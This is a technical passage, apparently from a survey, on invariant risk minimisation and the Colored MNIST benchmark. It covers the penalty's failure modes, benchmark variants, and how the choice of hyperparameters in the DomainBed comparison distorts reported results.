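Ahuja and colleagues also tried minimising the loss in whichever training environment had the higher loss, but this reached only 15.2% test accuracy. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so this method still favours colour.

### IRM and its practical penalty

IRM uses the one clue in the training data that colour is unreliable, which is that its strength differs between the two environments. It treats a network as a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, followed by a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to find features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once:

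$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e .$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. For the usual losses, the condition means that the average label for a given feature value must be the same in every environment. Colour does not meet this condition, because about 80% of red images have label 1 in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape does, because an image of a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both.

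This problem is hard to solve directly, since checking the condition means training a separate classifier for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \,\mid\, w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 .$$

The network now produces the prediction, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier equal to 1. The gradient measures whether an environment's loss would fall if every output were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero if the outputs already have the best scale for that environment. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gradient term counts relative to the ordinary loss.

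A small calculation shows how the penalty detects colour. Labels and colours are $+1$ or $-1$, the loss is half the squared error, and the model predicts $c$ times the colour. The gradient is $c^2 - 0.6c$ in the environment with a colour error of 0.2 and $c^2 - 0.8c$ in the one with an error of 0.1. The first is zero at $c = 0.6$ and the second at $c = 0.8$, so no non-zero value of $c$ makes both zero. At $c = 0.7$, the gradients are $+0.07$ and $-0.07$, so slightly lowering confidence in colour would reduce the loss in the first environment and increase it in the second. A model that predicts $c$ times the shape has a gradient of $c^2 - 0.5c$ in both environments, which is zero at $c = 0.5$.

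A model that always outputs zero also has no penalty. The ordinary loss term is there to rule it out.

*Fishr* lists a penalty weight of 1 for the first 190 of the 501 steps in the Colored MNIST experiment, and about 91,000 for the rest. At the higher weight, even the small gradients in the example would far outweigh the ordinary loss. Arjovsky and colleagues picked these settings from 50 random trials by a rule that included test accuracy, which favours IRM over ERM. Each step used all 25,000 images from each environment. For training in smaller batches, Arjovsky and colleagues propose multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches, because squaring a single noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average.

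IRM scores 66.9% at test, 49.8 points above ERM and 6.1 below the grey-image model. Part of the 6.1-point gap is due to colour and part to poorer recognition of the digits. If accuracy changes linearly with cue strength, as in the cow-camel example, IRM's two reported scores imply that it would score about 69% on images where colour carries no information, compared with about 73% for the grey model. On this rough estimate, about 4 of the 6 points would remain on such images. If IRM memorised some of its training images, the share due to colour is smaller still.

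The researchers also checked for invariance without using accuracy. For each value of the network's output, they plotted how often the label was 1 in each of the three environments. The curves lay closer together for IRM than for ERM, but the IRM curves still separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that there were too few images there to detect small differences between the training environments.

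When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the experiment, the results were much less stable. Over ten runs, IRM scored 59.3% in training and 62.8% at test, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points at test. The higher test score could mean that the model used colour slightly in the reversed direction, but the 3.5-point difference is well within that spread. Their grey-image model scored 71.4% at test, compared with 73.0% in the original. A method's score is therefore best compared with that of a grey-image model from the same study.

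A good score on this dataset is also weak evidence for IRM's definition of invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the digits and the balance of labels are the same in all three environments. Conditional domain adaptation, an older family of methods that match the distribution of features within each class, could therefore in principle solve the task equally well, although it would fail if the mix of digits changed. Puli and colleagues reached 75% test accuracy by reweighting the training images so that colour no longer predicted the label. Unlike IRM, their method requires the colour of each training image. Their experiment also used only the digits 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart.

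### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues built the two-bit model introduced earlier to calculate the best predictor for each objective exactly. The label and both bits are $+1$ or $-1$. The shape bit differs from the label with probability $\alpha$, and the colour bit differs from it with a probability $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment.

In the original settings, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and $\beta_e$ is 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's output when the shape bit is $+1$. The outputs for a shape bit of $-1$ follow from these, because reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. The losses are half the mean squared error.

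| Predictor | Output, colour $+1$ | Output, colour $-1$ | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.985 | 10% |
| IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | – |

ERM's outputs are the average labels in the combined training data, while IRM's depend only on shape. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, finds the same predictor here as the full definition when its penalty weight is unlimited. The same predictor is better on both loss and accuracy.

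In the other case, shape is more reliable than colour. Kamath and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, and they set $\beta_e$ to 0.2 and 0.25 in training and again to 0.9 at test.

| Predictor | Output, colour $+1$ | Output, colour $-1$ | Training losses | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 | 90% |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 | 90% |
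| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 | 90% |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

All three trained predictors now follow shape in their yes/no answers. Each is right 90% of the time in every environment, with a train-test gap of zero, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them, but their losses differ. IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is more than twice that of the predictor it is supposed to approximate.

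The difference is in confidence. When the bits conflict at test, the shape bit is almost always right, and the average label is about 0.98 in the direction of shape. IRMv1 outputs only 0.294 on those inputs, which make up 82% of the test data. When the bits agree, the two labels are equally likely, but IRMv1 outputs 0.956. This dependence on colour does not show up in accuracy at the usual threshold, but it would affect anyone who uses the outputs as probabilities or changes the threshold for a positive answer.

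### How colour gets past the penalty

The full definition of IRM requires the right average label at every output value. IRMv1 checks only the best overall scale in each environment, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the second case, the predictor is slightly overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they conflict, and the two errors cancel exactly in each training environment.

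The algebra, which Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied to Kamath and colleagues, shows when this can happen. Let the predictor be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the shape bit and $x_2$ the colour bit, and write $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$. A zero penalty in environment $e$ requires

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e .$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One way to satisfy it is to ignore colour, with $w_2 = 0$. The equation then gives either the shape predictor, $w_1 = a$, or the predictor that is always zero. The other way is to use colour, with

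$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}} .$$

These extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$. For shape noise below one half, that means $\alpha$ must be less than about 0.146. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights are 0.625 and 0.331, which add up to the 0.956 in the table. With $\alpha = 0.25$, no such solution exists.

The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST therefore makes ERM more likely to rely on colour and also puts the benchmark in a range where IRMv1 has no false solution of this kind. The threshold depends on the loss function, and for logistic loss Kamath and colleagues found the same failure below a noise level of about 0.077. A benchmark could reveal the problem if it tested several noise levels and reported the loss at each.

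More training environments would not remove the unwanted solutions, because these do not depend on $b_e$ and so satisfy the condition in every environment with the same shape noise. IRMv1 picks the same colour-dependent predictor however many environments it is trained on, as long as their colour errors are all below 0.28. In the linear tests, by contrast, additional environments could rule out false solutions. Raising the penalty weight makes the result worse in this case, because it moves the predictor steadily away from ERM's and towards greater use of colour.

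### Finite samples and real networks

These calculations assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the shape noise will differ slightly between environments, so even shape is not perfectly stable. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by setting the shape noise in three training environments to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 instead of 0.25, and making similarly small changes to the colour noise. With an unlimited penalty weight, IRMv1 then learned to output zero for every input. A moderate weight avoided this collapse, but they know of no principled way to choose one.

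*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) removes much of this variation by fixing the number of label flips within each digit and using the same images and flipped labels in all four training environments. It keeps the division into 0-4 and 5-9 and the 25% flips, but replaces colour with a bright marker in the corner as the cue. Differences between the environments then come from the marker and not from chance differences in the digits or their labels. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) instead adds a third parameter to the two-bit model for noise in the observed features that differs between environments.

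Kamath and colleagues tested whether the failure carries over to networks by training on coloured digits with squared loss and 100 randomly chosen settings. With the original noise levels, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on test loss but fell short of the best shape predictor. However, choosing the run with the lowest training objective would have given a model notably worse at test than always predicting zero.

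With 10% shape noise, IRMv1's advantage disappeared. Its test loss was about the same as ERM's, although the exact calculation predicts that it will do worse. The predicted failure was easier to see in a network that received the grey image and the colour through separate branches, which came closer to the two-bit model. It was clearest when the two features swapped roles, so that colour was the stable one, and was generally less visible with logistic loss. The experiments confirm that IRMv1's success on Colored MNIST depends on the noise level, but give weaker support to the prediction that it will do worse than ERM.

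## Variants of Colored MNIST that expose methods fitted to the original

In the training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does. A method can therefore succeed by learning the second most predictive feature, without any test of whether that feature is stable. Changing how the dataset is constructed shows which methods depend on such regularities.

### Making shape the stronger feature

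In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) introduced InverseColoredMNIST, which changes the noise levels in Colored MNIST so that shape predicts the label better than colour does. Shape is still the core feature and colour is still the cue.

The table gives test accuracy on both datasets. PI ("predict then interpolate") is designed to learn the second-easiest feature. The other methods new to this comparison are spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, and CLOvE, which penalises badly calibrated confidence.

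| Method | ColoredMNIST | InverseColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 70.9 | 51.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.4 | 81.9 |
| IGA | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| IRMv1 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| REx | 69.9 | 84.0 |
| Fishr | 69.4 | 82.6 |
| CLOvE | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| ERM | 35.6 | 71.7 |

PI falls from first place on the original dataset to last on the variant, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the easier of the two. In outline, methods of this kind train an ordinary model, split the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong, and then train a second model that has to do well on both parts. On the original dataset, the first model follows colour. Colour therefore predicts the label correctly for every example in one part and none in the other, while shape predicts it correctly for 75% of the examples in each, so the second model learns shape. When shape is the stronger feature, the first model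 follows shape, and the same procedure pushes the second model towards colour.

PI's 51.0% is no better than guessing. If the test colours still agree with the label only 10% of the time, a model that used only colour would score 10%, so PI probably learned a mixture of the two features.

ERM improves for the opposite reason. It relies on the strongest feature, which is now the right one to use. It still trails REx by 12 points, possibly because a real network, unlike the two-bit model, cannot always identify the digit from its shape, and colour can then change its prediction.

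The ERM scores do not come from ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues first built a set of features with their own algorithm, Bonsai, which trains one network, trains a second to do well on both the examples the first got right and those it got wrong, and then trains a third to reproduce the outputs of both. They froze those features and trained only a classifier on top, for ERM and the six penalised methods but not for PI. The comparison therefore tests which of two ready-made features a method picks, and provides little evidence about whether it can learn shape from pixels. ERM trained from scratch scored 27.3% on the original dataset, and there is no matching figure for the inverse one. The researchers also chose settings using test accuracy.

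They froze the features because further training pulled the network towards colour, even when they started six penalised methods from a network that had learned only shape and used the largest penalty weight in their search.

The penalised methods also needed retuning for the inverse version. For spectral decoupling, Zhang and colleagues searched penalty weights from 10 to 1,000 on the original and from 0.05 to 5 on the inverse version. For CLOvE, they divided the whole range by 1,000.

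The paper does not state the variant's noise levels, so readers cannot calculate its ceiling. REx's score suggests that shape agrees with the label at least 84% of the time. The higher scores in the right-hand column therefore mostly reflect an easier task, and only comparisons within a column mean much. The inverse dataset separates the penalised methods better than the original does. On the inverse dataset, their scores span 12 points instead of 2, and CLOvE is no better than ERM.

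### Changing the mix of digits and shades

The original recipe is a pure correlation shift, with the same mix of digits and labels in every environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adds a change in the mix of digits or shades in three variants, each with an adjustable proportion $p$:

- **Class imbalance:** $p$ is the share of images that show the digits 0 to 4. This also changes the balance of labels.
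- **Digit imbalance:** $p$ is the share that show 1, 2, 6 or 7, after the removal of all 0s and 5s.
- **Colour imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, in four separate channels, and $p$ is the share of red images that use the first red and of green images that use the first green.

The training environments overlap less as $p$ falls from 0.5, and at $p = 0$ they do not overlap at all. Colour strength still differs between them as in the original.

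With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, REx beat IRM in all three variants. To check whether this result depended on those settings, the researchers drew 340 random combinations for each value of $p$ and counted how many gave better than 50% test accuracy, a low bar because 50% is chance level. At small values of $p$, IRM never did. REx succeeded in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance and 23.7% with digit imbalance, both at $p = 0.1$, and in 2.0% with colour imbalance at $p = 0.2$. REx can solve these problems where IRM apparently cannot, but most of its runs also failed.

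The colour variant shows why IRM struggles. Kamath and colleagues explain that IRM's condition compares average labels only for feature values that occur in both environments. At $p = 0$ the environments share no shades, so a model can predict 0.6 times the colour for the shades in the first environment and 0.8 times the colour for those in the second. Each multiplier is the best for its environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero even though the model uses only colour. The model's losses (half the mean squared error) are 0.32 and 0.18, both below the shape predictor's 0.375, so its IRMv1 objective is lower. REx penalises the colour model for the difference between its two losses but does not penalise the shape predictor, whose loss is 0.375 in both environments.

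This advantage depends on the kind of shift. In the linear simulations, REx failed when the noise in the target varied, because the correct model then has unequal losses.

### Models that learn "not this colour"

A model can reach high test accuracy on Colored MNIST by predicting the opposite of the label that a digit's colour indicated in training. The REx paper's plots of success rates therefore count a run as successful only if its training accuracy also exceeds its test accuracy. The paper argues that a model that fails this condition has usually learned a degenerate rule such as "not color".

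Milder forms of this error also leave a trace. Suppose a model follows shape, except that in a fraction $r$ of the cases where shape and colour point to the same label it gives the opposite answer. With the original probabilities, its expected accuracies are

$$A_{\text{train}} = 75 - 60r, \qquad A_{\text{test}} = 75 + 15r .$$

At $r = 0.1$ the model scores 69% in training and 76.5% at test. At $r = 1$ it follows the "not this colour" rule entirely and scores 15% in training and 90% at test. Test accuracy rises as the model gets worse at the intended task, so anyone who selects runs by test accuracy will tend to pick these models.

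REx often had more satisfactory settings than IRM when $p$ was below 0.5, but the order reversed above 0.5 because REx produced degenerate models more often.

The rule is a useful but rough diagnostic. Random variation can push test accuracy slightly above training accuracy in a sound model. Memorising training images raises training accuracy, which can hide a reversed model, so it is better to compare test accuracy with accuracy on unseen images from the training environments.

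Accuracy can also fail to reveal that a model uses colour. In the two-bit model with 10% shape noise, one of the false solutions to the IRMv1 penalty gives colour a negative weight. Its predictions still follow shape, so its accuracy is 90% in every environment. But its loss is about 0.35 and 0.33 in the two training environments and 0.12 at test, while the shape predictor's loss is 0.18 in all three. Ranking by test loss alone would therefore favour the solution with the negative colour weight.

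### Swapping the roles of shape and colour

InverseColoredMNIST would not expose a method that discards colour. Converting every image to grey gives a nearly perfect score on both versions, but only because the person who chose that step already knew that colour was the spurious feature.

IRMv1 most clearly underperformed ERM when Kamath and colleagues made colour the stable feature and let the digit's link to the label vary. This swap only renames the bits in the two-bit model, but it changes the task a lot for a network, since colour is much easier to read from pixels than shape. They ran the swap with both of their noise settings and trained two reference networks, one on colour alone and one on the grey digit alone.

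The table gives the test accuracy that four simple rules would have in each combination, assuming no mistakes in reading the digits. The stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time when it is the weaker one in training and 90% when it is the stronger one. The unstable feature agrees with the label 10% of the time at test.

| Stable feature | Stronger in training | Follow the strongest | Follow the second | Ignore colour | Follow the stable one |
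|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 10 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Shape | Shape | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Colour | Shape | 10 | 75 | 10 | 75 |
| Colour | Colour | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

The first row is the original benchmark, where three of the four rules get the maximum score. Each shortcut fails in at least two rows.

Role swaps work on photographs too. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the model had to classify the background and the bird became the cue. With a cue strength of 95%, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, against 73.8% on the usual task. Networks are evidently not just biased towards backgrounds, since this one relied on the bird when the bird was the cue.

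### More classes and a range of cue strengths

Other versions use more than two classes. Kirichenko and colleagues used five, the digit pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7 and 8-9, and gave each class its own colour. In training, an image gets its class colour with probability $p_{\text{corr}}$ and otherwise one of the other four at random. In validation and test data, all five colours are equally likely for every image. Ten-class versions give every digit its own class and colour.

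The researchers trained a small convolutional network at six cue strengths. The table shows worst-group accuracy over the 25 combinations of class and colour, averaged over three runs. The second row shows results for the same networks after they refitted only the last layer on held-out images with balanced groups.

| Cue strength in training | None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
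| ERM | 94.5 | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Last layer refitted | – | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

If a study reported only one column, the benefit of refitting could look like 9 points or 80, depending on the column. The runs also vary most where ERM's curve is falling, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points at 0.9 compared with 2.2 at 0.8.

The decline tracks the number of off-colour training images. With about 54,000 training images in total, each off-colour combination has roughly 540 examples at a strength of 0.8, 135 at 0.95 and 13 at 0.995. At 1.0 there are none, so the training data give no way to tell whether the label refers to shape or colour. The refitted layer still reaches 77.3%, so the network had encoded a good deal about shape even though its predictions followed colour.

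Unlike the original, this recipe has no label noise, so colour is less reliable than digit shape at every correlation strength below 1.0. A network that relies on colour therefore makes avoidable errors on its training distribution, and more examples of the rare colour-digit combinations could correct this.

Varying the correlation between colour and label at test time shows how much a trained model depends on colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* plots loss and accuracy for models trained on the usual two environments and tested on a range of others. Raising the REx penalty made both measures vary less across the test environments. Choosing the penalty weight that minimised the higher of the two training losses would have given a weight of 100, although heavier penalties reduced the variation further.

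Testing in a single environment can rank predictors incorrectly. In the two-bit model with 10% shape noise, IRMv1's colour-dependent predictor would outperform the shape predictor on a test set with 25% colour errors, but not on one with 40%.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, tested a diagnostic tool rather than a training method. Their tool fits a linear classifier that predicts which images a model will get wrong. They planted increasingly strong correlations between age and gender in CelebA, and the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the correlation strength.

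### One name for several datasets

All the scores below are for ERM on a dataset called Colored MNIST, ColoredMNIST or ColorMNIST.

| Study | Classes | Colour at test | Score reported | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | Reversed | Accuracy | 17.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, from scratch | 2 | Reversed | Accuracy, tuned on test data | 27.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, frozen features | 2 | Reversed | Accuracy, tuned on test data | 35.6 |
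| *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, DomainBed | 2 | Reversed in one of three test sets | Average accuracy | 52.0 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, strength 0.9 | 5 | Random | Worst-group accuracy | 66.0 |

In one table of the REx paper, IRM beats ERM by 49.8 points, and in another it trails by 0.2. The second table comes from DomainBed, a suite for comparing methods that uses each environment in turn as the test set and does not tune on that environment. Someone who took a new method's score from one protocol and the baseline's score from the other could report a 35-point improvement even if the new method were no better than the baseline.

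The same accuracy can mean different things on different variants. A model that uses only colour scores 10% on the original test set, far below chance, because the link between colour and label is reversed from training. It also scores 10% on a ten-class version with random test colours, but there 10% is chance.

Names do not settle the matter, since Zhang and colleagues themselves call their variant ReverseColoredMNIST in the introduction and InverseColoredMNIST in the experiments. To identify a version, a paper has to state:

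- which digits belong to each class, and any digits left out
- the rate of label noise, and whether the colours follow the labels before or after the flips
- the number of colours, and how images that do not get their class colour are coloured
- the cue strength in every training, validation and test set, which also shows whether the test colours are reversed or random
- the number of environments and images, and whether the mix of classes, digits and shades is the same in each
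- the network and its starting point, including any pretrained or frozen features
- the data used to choose settings and checkpoints
- whether the score is an average or a worst-group figure, which test sets it covers, and whether it counts the noisy labels or the clean ones

Most mistakes in such a description are easy to spot if it also gives the scores of a rule that uses only colour and of a network trained on grey images. The colour-only score follows from the stated probabilities, so if the measured score does not match, the data differ from the description.

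## Who chooses the hyperparameters: the DomainBed comparison

Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings on Colored MNIST partly by test accuracy, and IRM beat ERM by almost 50 points. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that this lead disappeared when the settings were chosen without test data, and was 12 points when they were chosen by test accuracy. Both of these comparisons used the same trained networks, so the difference between them came from the selection rule.

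### Why ordinary validation fails

Researchers normally hold back part of the training data, try several hyperparameter settings, and keep the one that does best on the held-back part. This works because the held-back data and the test data come from the same distribution. In research on out-of-distribution generalisation, the test distribution is supposed to be unknown, so researchers have no validation set drawn from it. Data held back from the training environments contain the spurious cue. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour scores 85% on such data and a perfect shape model scores 75%, so researchers who select by validation accuracy would choose the colour model.

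Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some researchers chose hyperparameters using little-studied heuristics, and that others did not report how they chose them. Readers of such papers cannot rule out that the researchers used the test data, and cannot tell whether a new method won because it was better or because its inventors tuned it more.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it needs its own assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. The paper therefore calls a method without a selection rule incomplete, and recommends that whoever proposes a method also specify the rule. For example, IRM with a penalty weight of zero is ERM, and with a very large weight it can collapse to a constant output, so the claim that IRM ignores colour has no definite meaning until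 someone says how to set the weight.

### Three selection rules

The comparison used three rules, each with its own assumption.

- **Training-domain validation:** Hold back part of every training environment, pool these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation:** For each candidate setting, train one model per training environment, leaving that environment out and testing the model on it. Keep the setting with the best average and retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from one wider population of environments.
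- **Test-domain validation, or oracle selection:** Keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment. This needs no assumption about the test data, because it uses them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they restricted it. Each method got 20 queries to the test environment, one per hyperparameter setting. They trained every model for the same number of steps and evaluated only the final checkpoint, which prevented them from stopping training when test accuracy peaked. As an alternative, they suggest borrowing from differential privacy by adding random noise to each accuracy figure before reporting it, so that repeated queries reveal less.

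### The protocol

DomainBed is software written for the comparison. Its first release contained nine training methods and seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST. Each environment in a dataset serves once as the test environment while the models train on the others.

The DomainBed comparison drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method and test environment. For IRM, the penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, and the number of steps before the penalty took effect ranged from 1 to 10,000. The comparison split each environment 80/20, using the larger part for training and final evaluation and the smaller part for selection.

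They then repeated the whole study three times, with new hyperparameter settings, initial weights and data splits. Many papers repeat only the final training run with different random seeds, which doesn't show how much the results depend on the settings the search happened to try. If method A beats method B, the random search may just have found a good setting for A. Nine methods, 20 settings and three repetitions make 540 networks for each choice of held-out environments, and they trained 45,900 networks in total.

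The Colored MNIST experiments used a small convolutional network and no data augmentation. The experiments on photograph datasets distorted colours and turned 10% of the training images grey. Greying the Colored MNIST images would remove the colour cue that models are meant to learn to ignore, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out using such prior knowledge for synthetic data. Their description of the dataset gives 0.3 as one of the three colour error rates, but their results use 0.2, as in the original Colored MNIST.

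### The scores behind the 52% average

The table shows test accuracy for each environment, labelled by the strength of its colour cue. Only the environment labelled 0.1 corresponds to the original test set, where the colours are reversed.

| Selection rule | Method | 0.9 held out | 0.8 held out | 0.1 held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
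| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

ERM did about as well as a grey-image network in two environments, and in the third it scored exactly what a colour-only model would. Averaging these results gives 52%, which misleadingly looks like slightly better than guessing.

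The two good scores are not evidence of robustness. When the environment with a strength of 0.8 is held out, the training environments have strengths of 0.9 and 0.1. Colour agrees with the label on half of the pooled images, so it does not predict the label and ERM learns shape. When the 0.9 environment is held out, the training strengths are 0.8 and 0.1, and the best colour rule is right on only 55% of the pooled images, compared with 75% for shape. Any competent method should therefore score a little over 70% in both cases, and only the reversed environment tests whether a method can avoid relying on a strong colour cue.

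Averaging across environments also shrinks the differences between methods. Under oracle selection, IRM leads ERM by 35 points in the reversed environment but by only 12 on average. An average can also make a failure look like a partial success. MMD, which matches the distribution of features across environments, came second to IRM under oracle selection with an average of 63.4%, but it scored 50.2% in the reversed environment, about the same as guessing. Of the nine methods, only IRM did clearly better than chance there, even though the settings were chosen using test data.

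### Why IRM's advantage appears only with the oracle

For each rule, we can calculate how a pure colour model and a perfect shape model would score on the data used for selection.

| Held out | Training strengths | Colour, training-domain validation | Colour, leave-one-domain-out | Shape, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8, 0.9 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 | 55 | 15 | 75 |

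With the reversed environment held out, both selection rules that avoid test data score a network that uses colour ten points higher than one that uses shape. The random search for IRM includes many settings in which the penalty has a small weight or starts late, and these behave much like ERM. Training-domain validation selects one of these, and the networks it selected scored about 10% at test. The oracle selected networks from the same search that averaged 65.2%, so at least one of the 20 IRM networks in a typical repetition must have learned to rely mainly on shape.

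This means that IRM as published gives a colour classifier when combined with the most common selection rule, not that IRM fails to learn shape. Aubin and colleagues' linear tests have the same problem, because Aubin and colleagues also chose settings on data in which the cue was still predictive.

Leave-one-domain-out fails differently when the reversed environment is among the training data. Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so holding one out leaves a single environment to train on. Within any single environment, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and IRM has no second environment to compare it with. A model that learns quickly therefore learns colour and scores 10% to 15% on the environment left out, while a model that learns almost nothing scores about 50%. The rule then favours hyperparameter settings that produce little learning, although according to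 the table it should favour shape. Models with these settings may still learn little when retrained on both environments, which is probably why IRM's scores of 49.3% and 49.5% are so close to chance.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation on several datasets. For ERM, average accuracy over all seven datasets was 67.0% with training-domain validation and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out. Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.5 points of that 3.2-point gap. Leave-one-domain-out might do better with more training environments.

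Across the seven datasets, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. The best method varied by dataset, and IRM's 0.3-point average lead over ERM under oracle selection came entirely from Colored MNIST.

### How much the settings matter

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly results on Colored MNIST depend on the number of epochs of ordinary ERM training before the penalty starts. They ran nine methods with 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 epochs. For each run, they used test accuracy to choose the best of five penalty weights and the best stopping point. All nine methods failed without pretraining, and too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. No method reached the 72.1% accuracy of their grey-image network with any amount of pretraining.

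IRM's score rose from 54.0% without pretraining to 68.9% with the best amount, so a researcher who chose this amount carelessly could report the same method as a failure or a success. The best amount also varied between methods, so giving every method the same schedule would not make the comparison fair.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes the same sensitivity in REx and IRM, and suggests a cause. A penalty that starts before the network has learned any useful features pushes it towards a constant output. If the penalty starts after the network has memorised its training images, the losses in all environments are close to zero and hardly differ, so the penalty has little effect. In the paper's experiments, raising the penalty after roughly 100 epochs worked best.

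In the paper, ERM trained for long enough drove down both the IRM and REx penalties, although neither was in its objective. A low penalty on the training data is therefore poor evidence of invariance, and choosing the model with the smallest penalty could select one that had memorised its training examples.

Random search works despite such sensitivity only if it draws enough settings. Suppose IRM worked only with a penalty weight above 1,000 that took effect between steps 100 and 1,000. About one in twelve of DomainBed's random draws would meet both conditions, so a search would find no working setting 18% of the time with 20 draws and 42% of the time with ten. This hypothetical example shows why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that a query-limited oracle can be pessimistic as well as optimistic.

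### The case for and against oracle selection

Oracle selection can show whether a bad score arises because none of the settings tried makes the method learn the core feature, or because some do and the selection rule does not pick them. For ERM on reversed colours, the best of 20 settings scored 30.0%, so no selection rule could have done better in that search. For IRM, oracle selection gave 65.2%, which shows that the method had learned something useful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this use as a stepping stone in research for methods that do not yet have a selection rule. They ask researchers to label such results clearly and state how they limited access to the test data.

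The objection to choosing hyperparameters on the test environment is that it changes the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls access to the test environment "inappropriate" because the aim is to generalise to unseen distributions. Someone with labelled test data could also train on them. On Colored MNIST, a few accuracy figures from the test environment are enough to tell that the correlation between colour and label reverses.

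Both positions are reasonable if the paper states which question it answers. No one defends comparing a method that was tuned on test data to a baseline that was not. In DomainBed's reversed environment, that comparison would increase IRM's lead from 35 points to 55.

The REx paper strikes through results that its researchers tuned on the test set, so readers can still see the numbers but cannot easily mistake them for fair ones. Zhang and colleagues disclose their test-set tuning in a footnote and argue that it favours ordinary ERM pretraining, which they were trying to improve on, because that approach depends most on choosing the right number of epochs. Stating the direction of the bias is more useful than only admitting to the tuning, though readers have to trust the argument.

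### Selecting without the test environment

One alternative is to tune on another dataset. The REx paper did this with two image collections, VLCS and PACS. It chose settings by test accuracy on VLCS, struck those results through, and applied the same settings to PACS. It points out that honest tuning is hard when each environment takes a turn as the test set, because anyone who has looked at results on one environment has seen data that will later be used for testing. On PACS, REx scored 71.1%, IRM 70.9% and ERM 70.6%. This approach avoids tuning on PACS test results, but it works only if good settings carry over between datasets, and some methods needed quite different settings on Colored MNIST and its inverse version.

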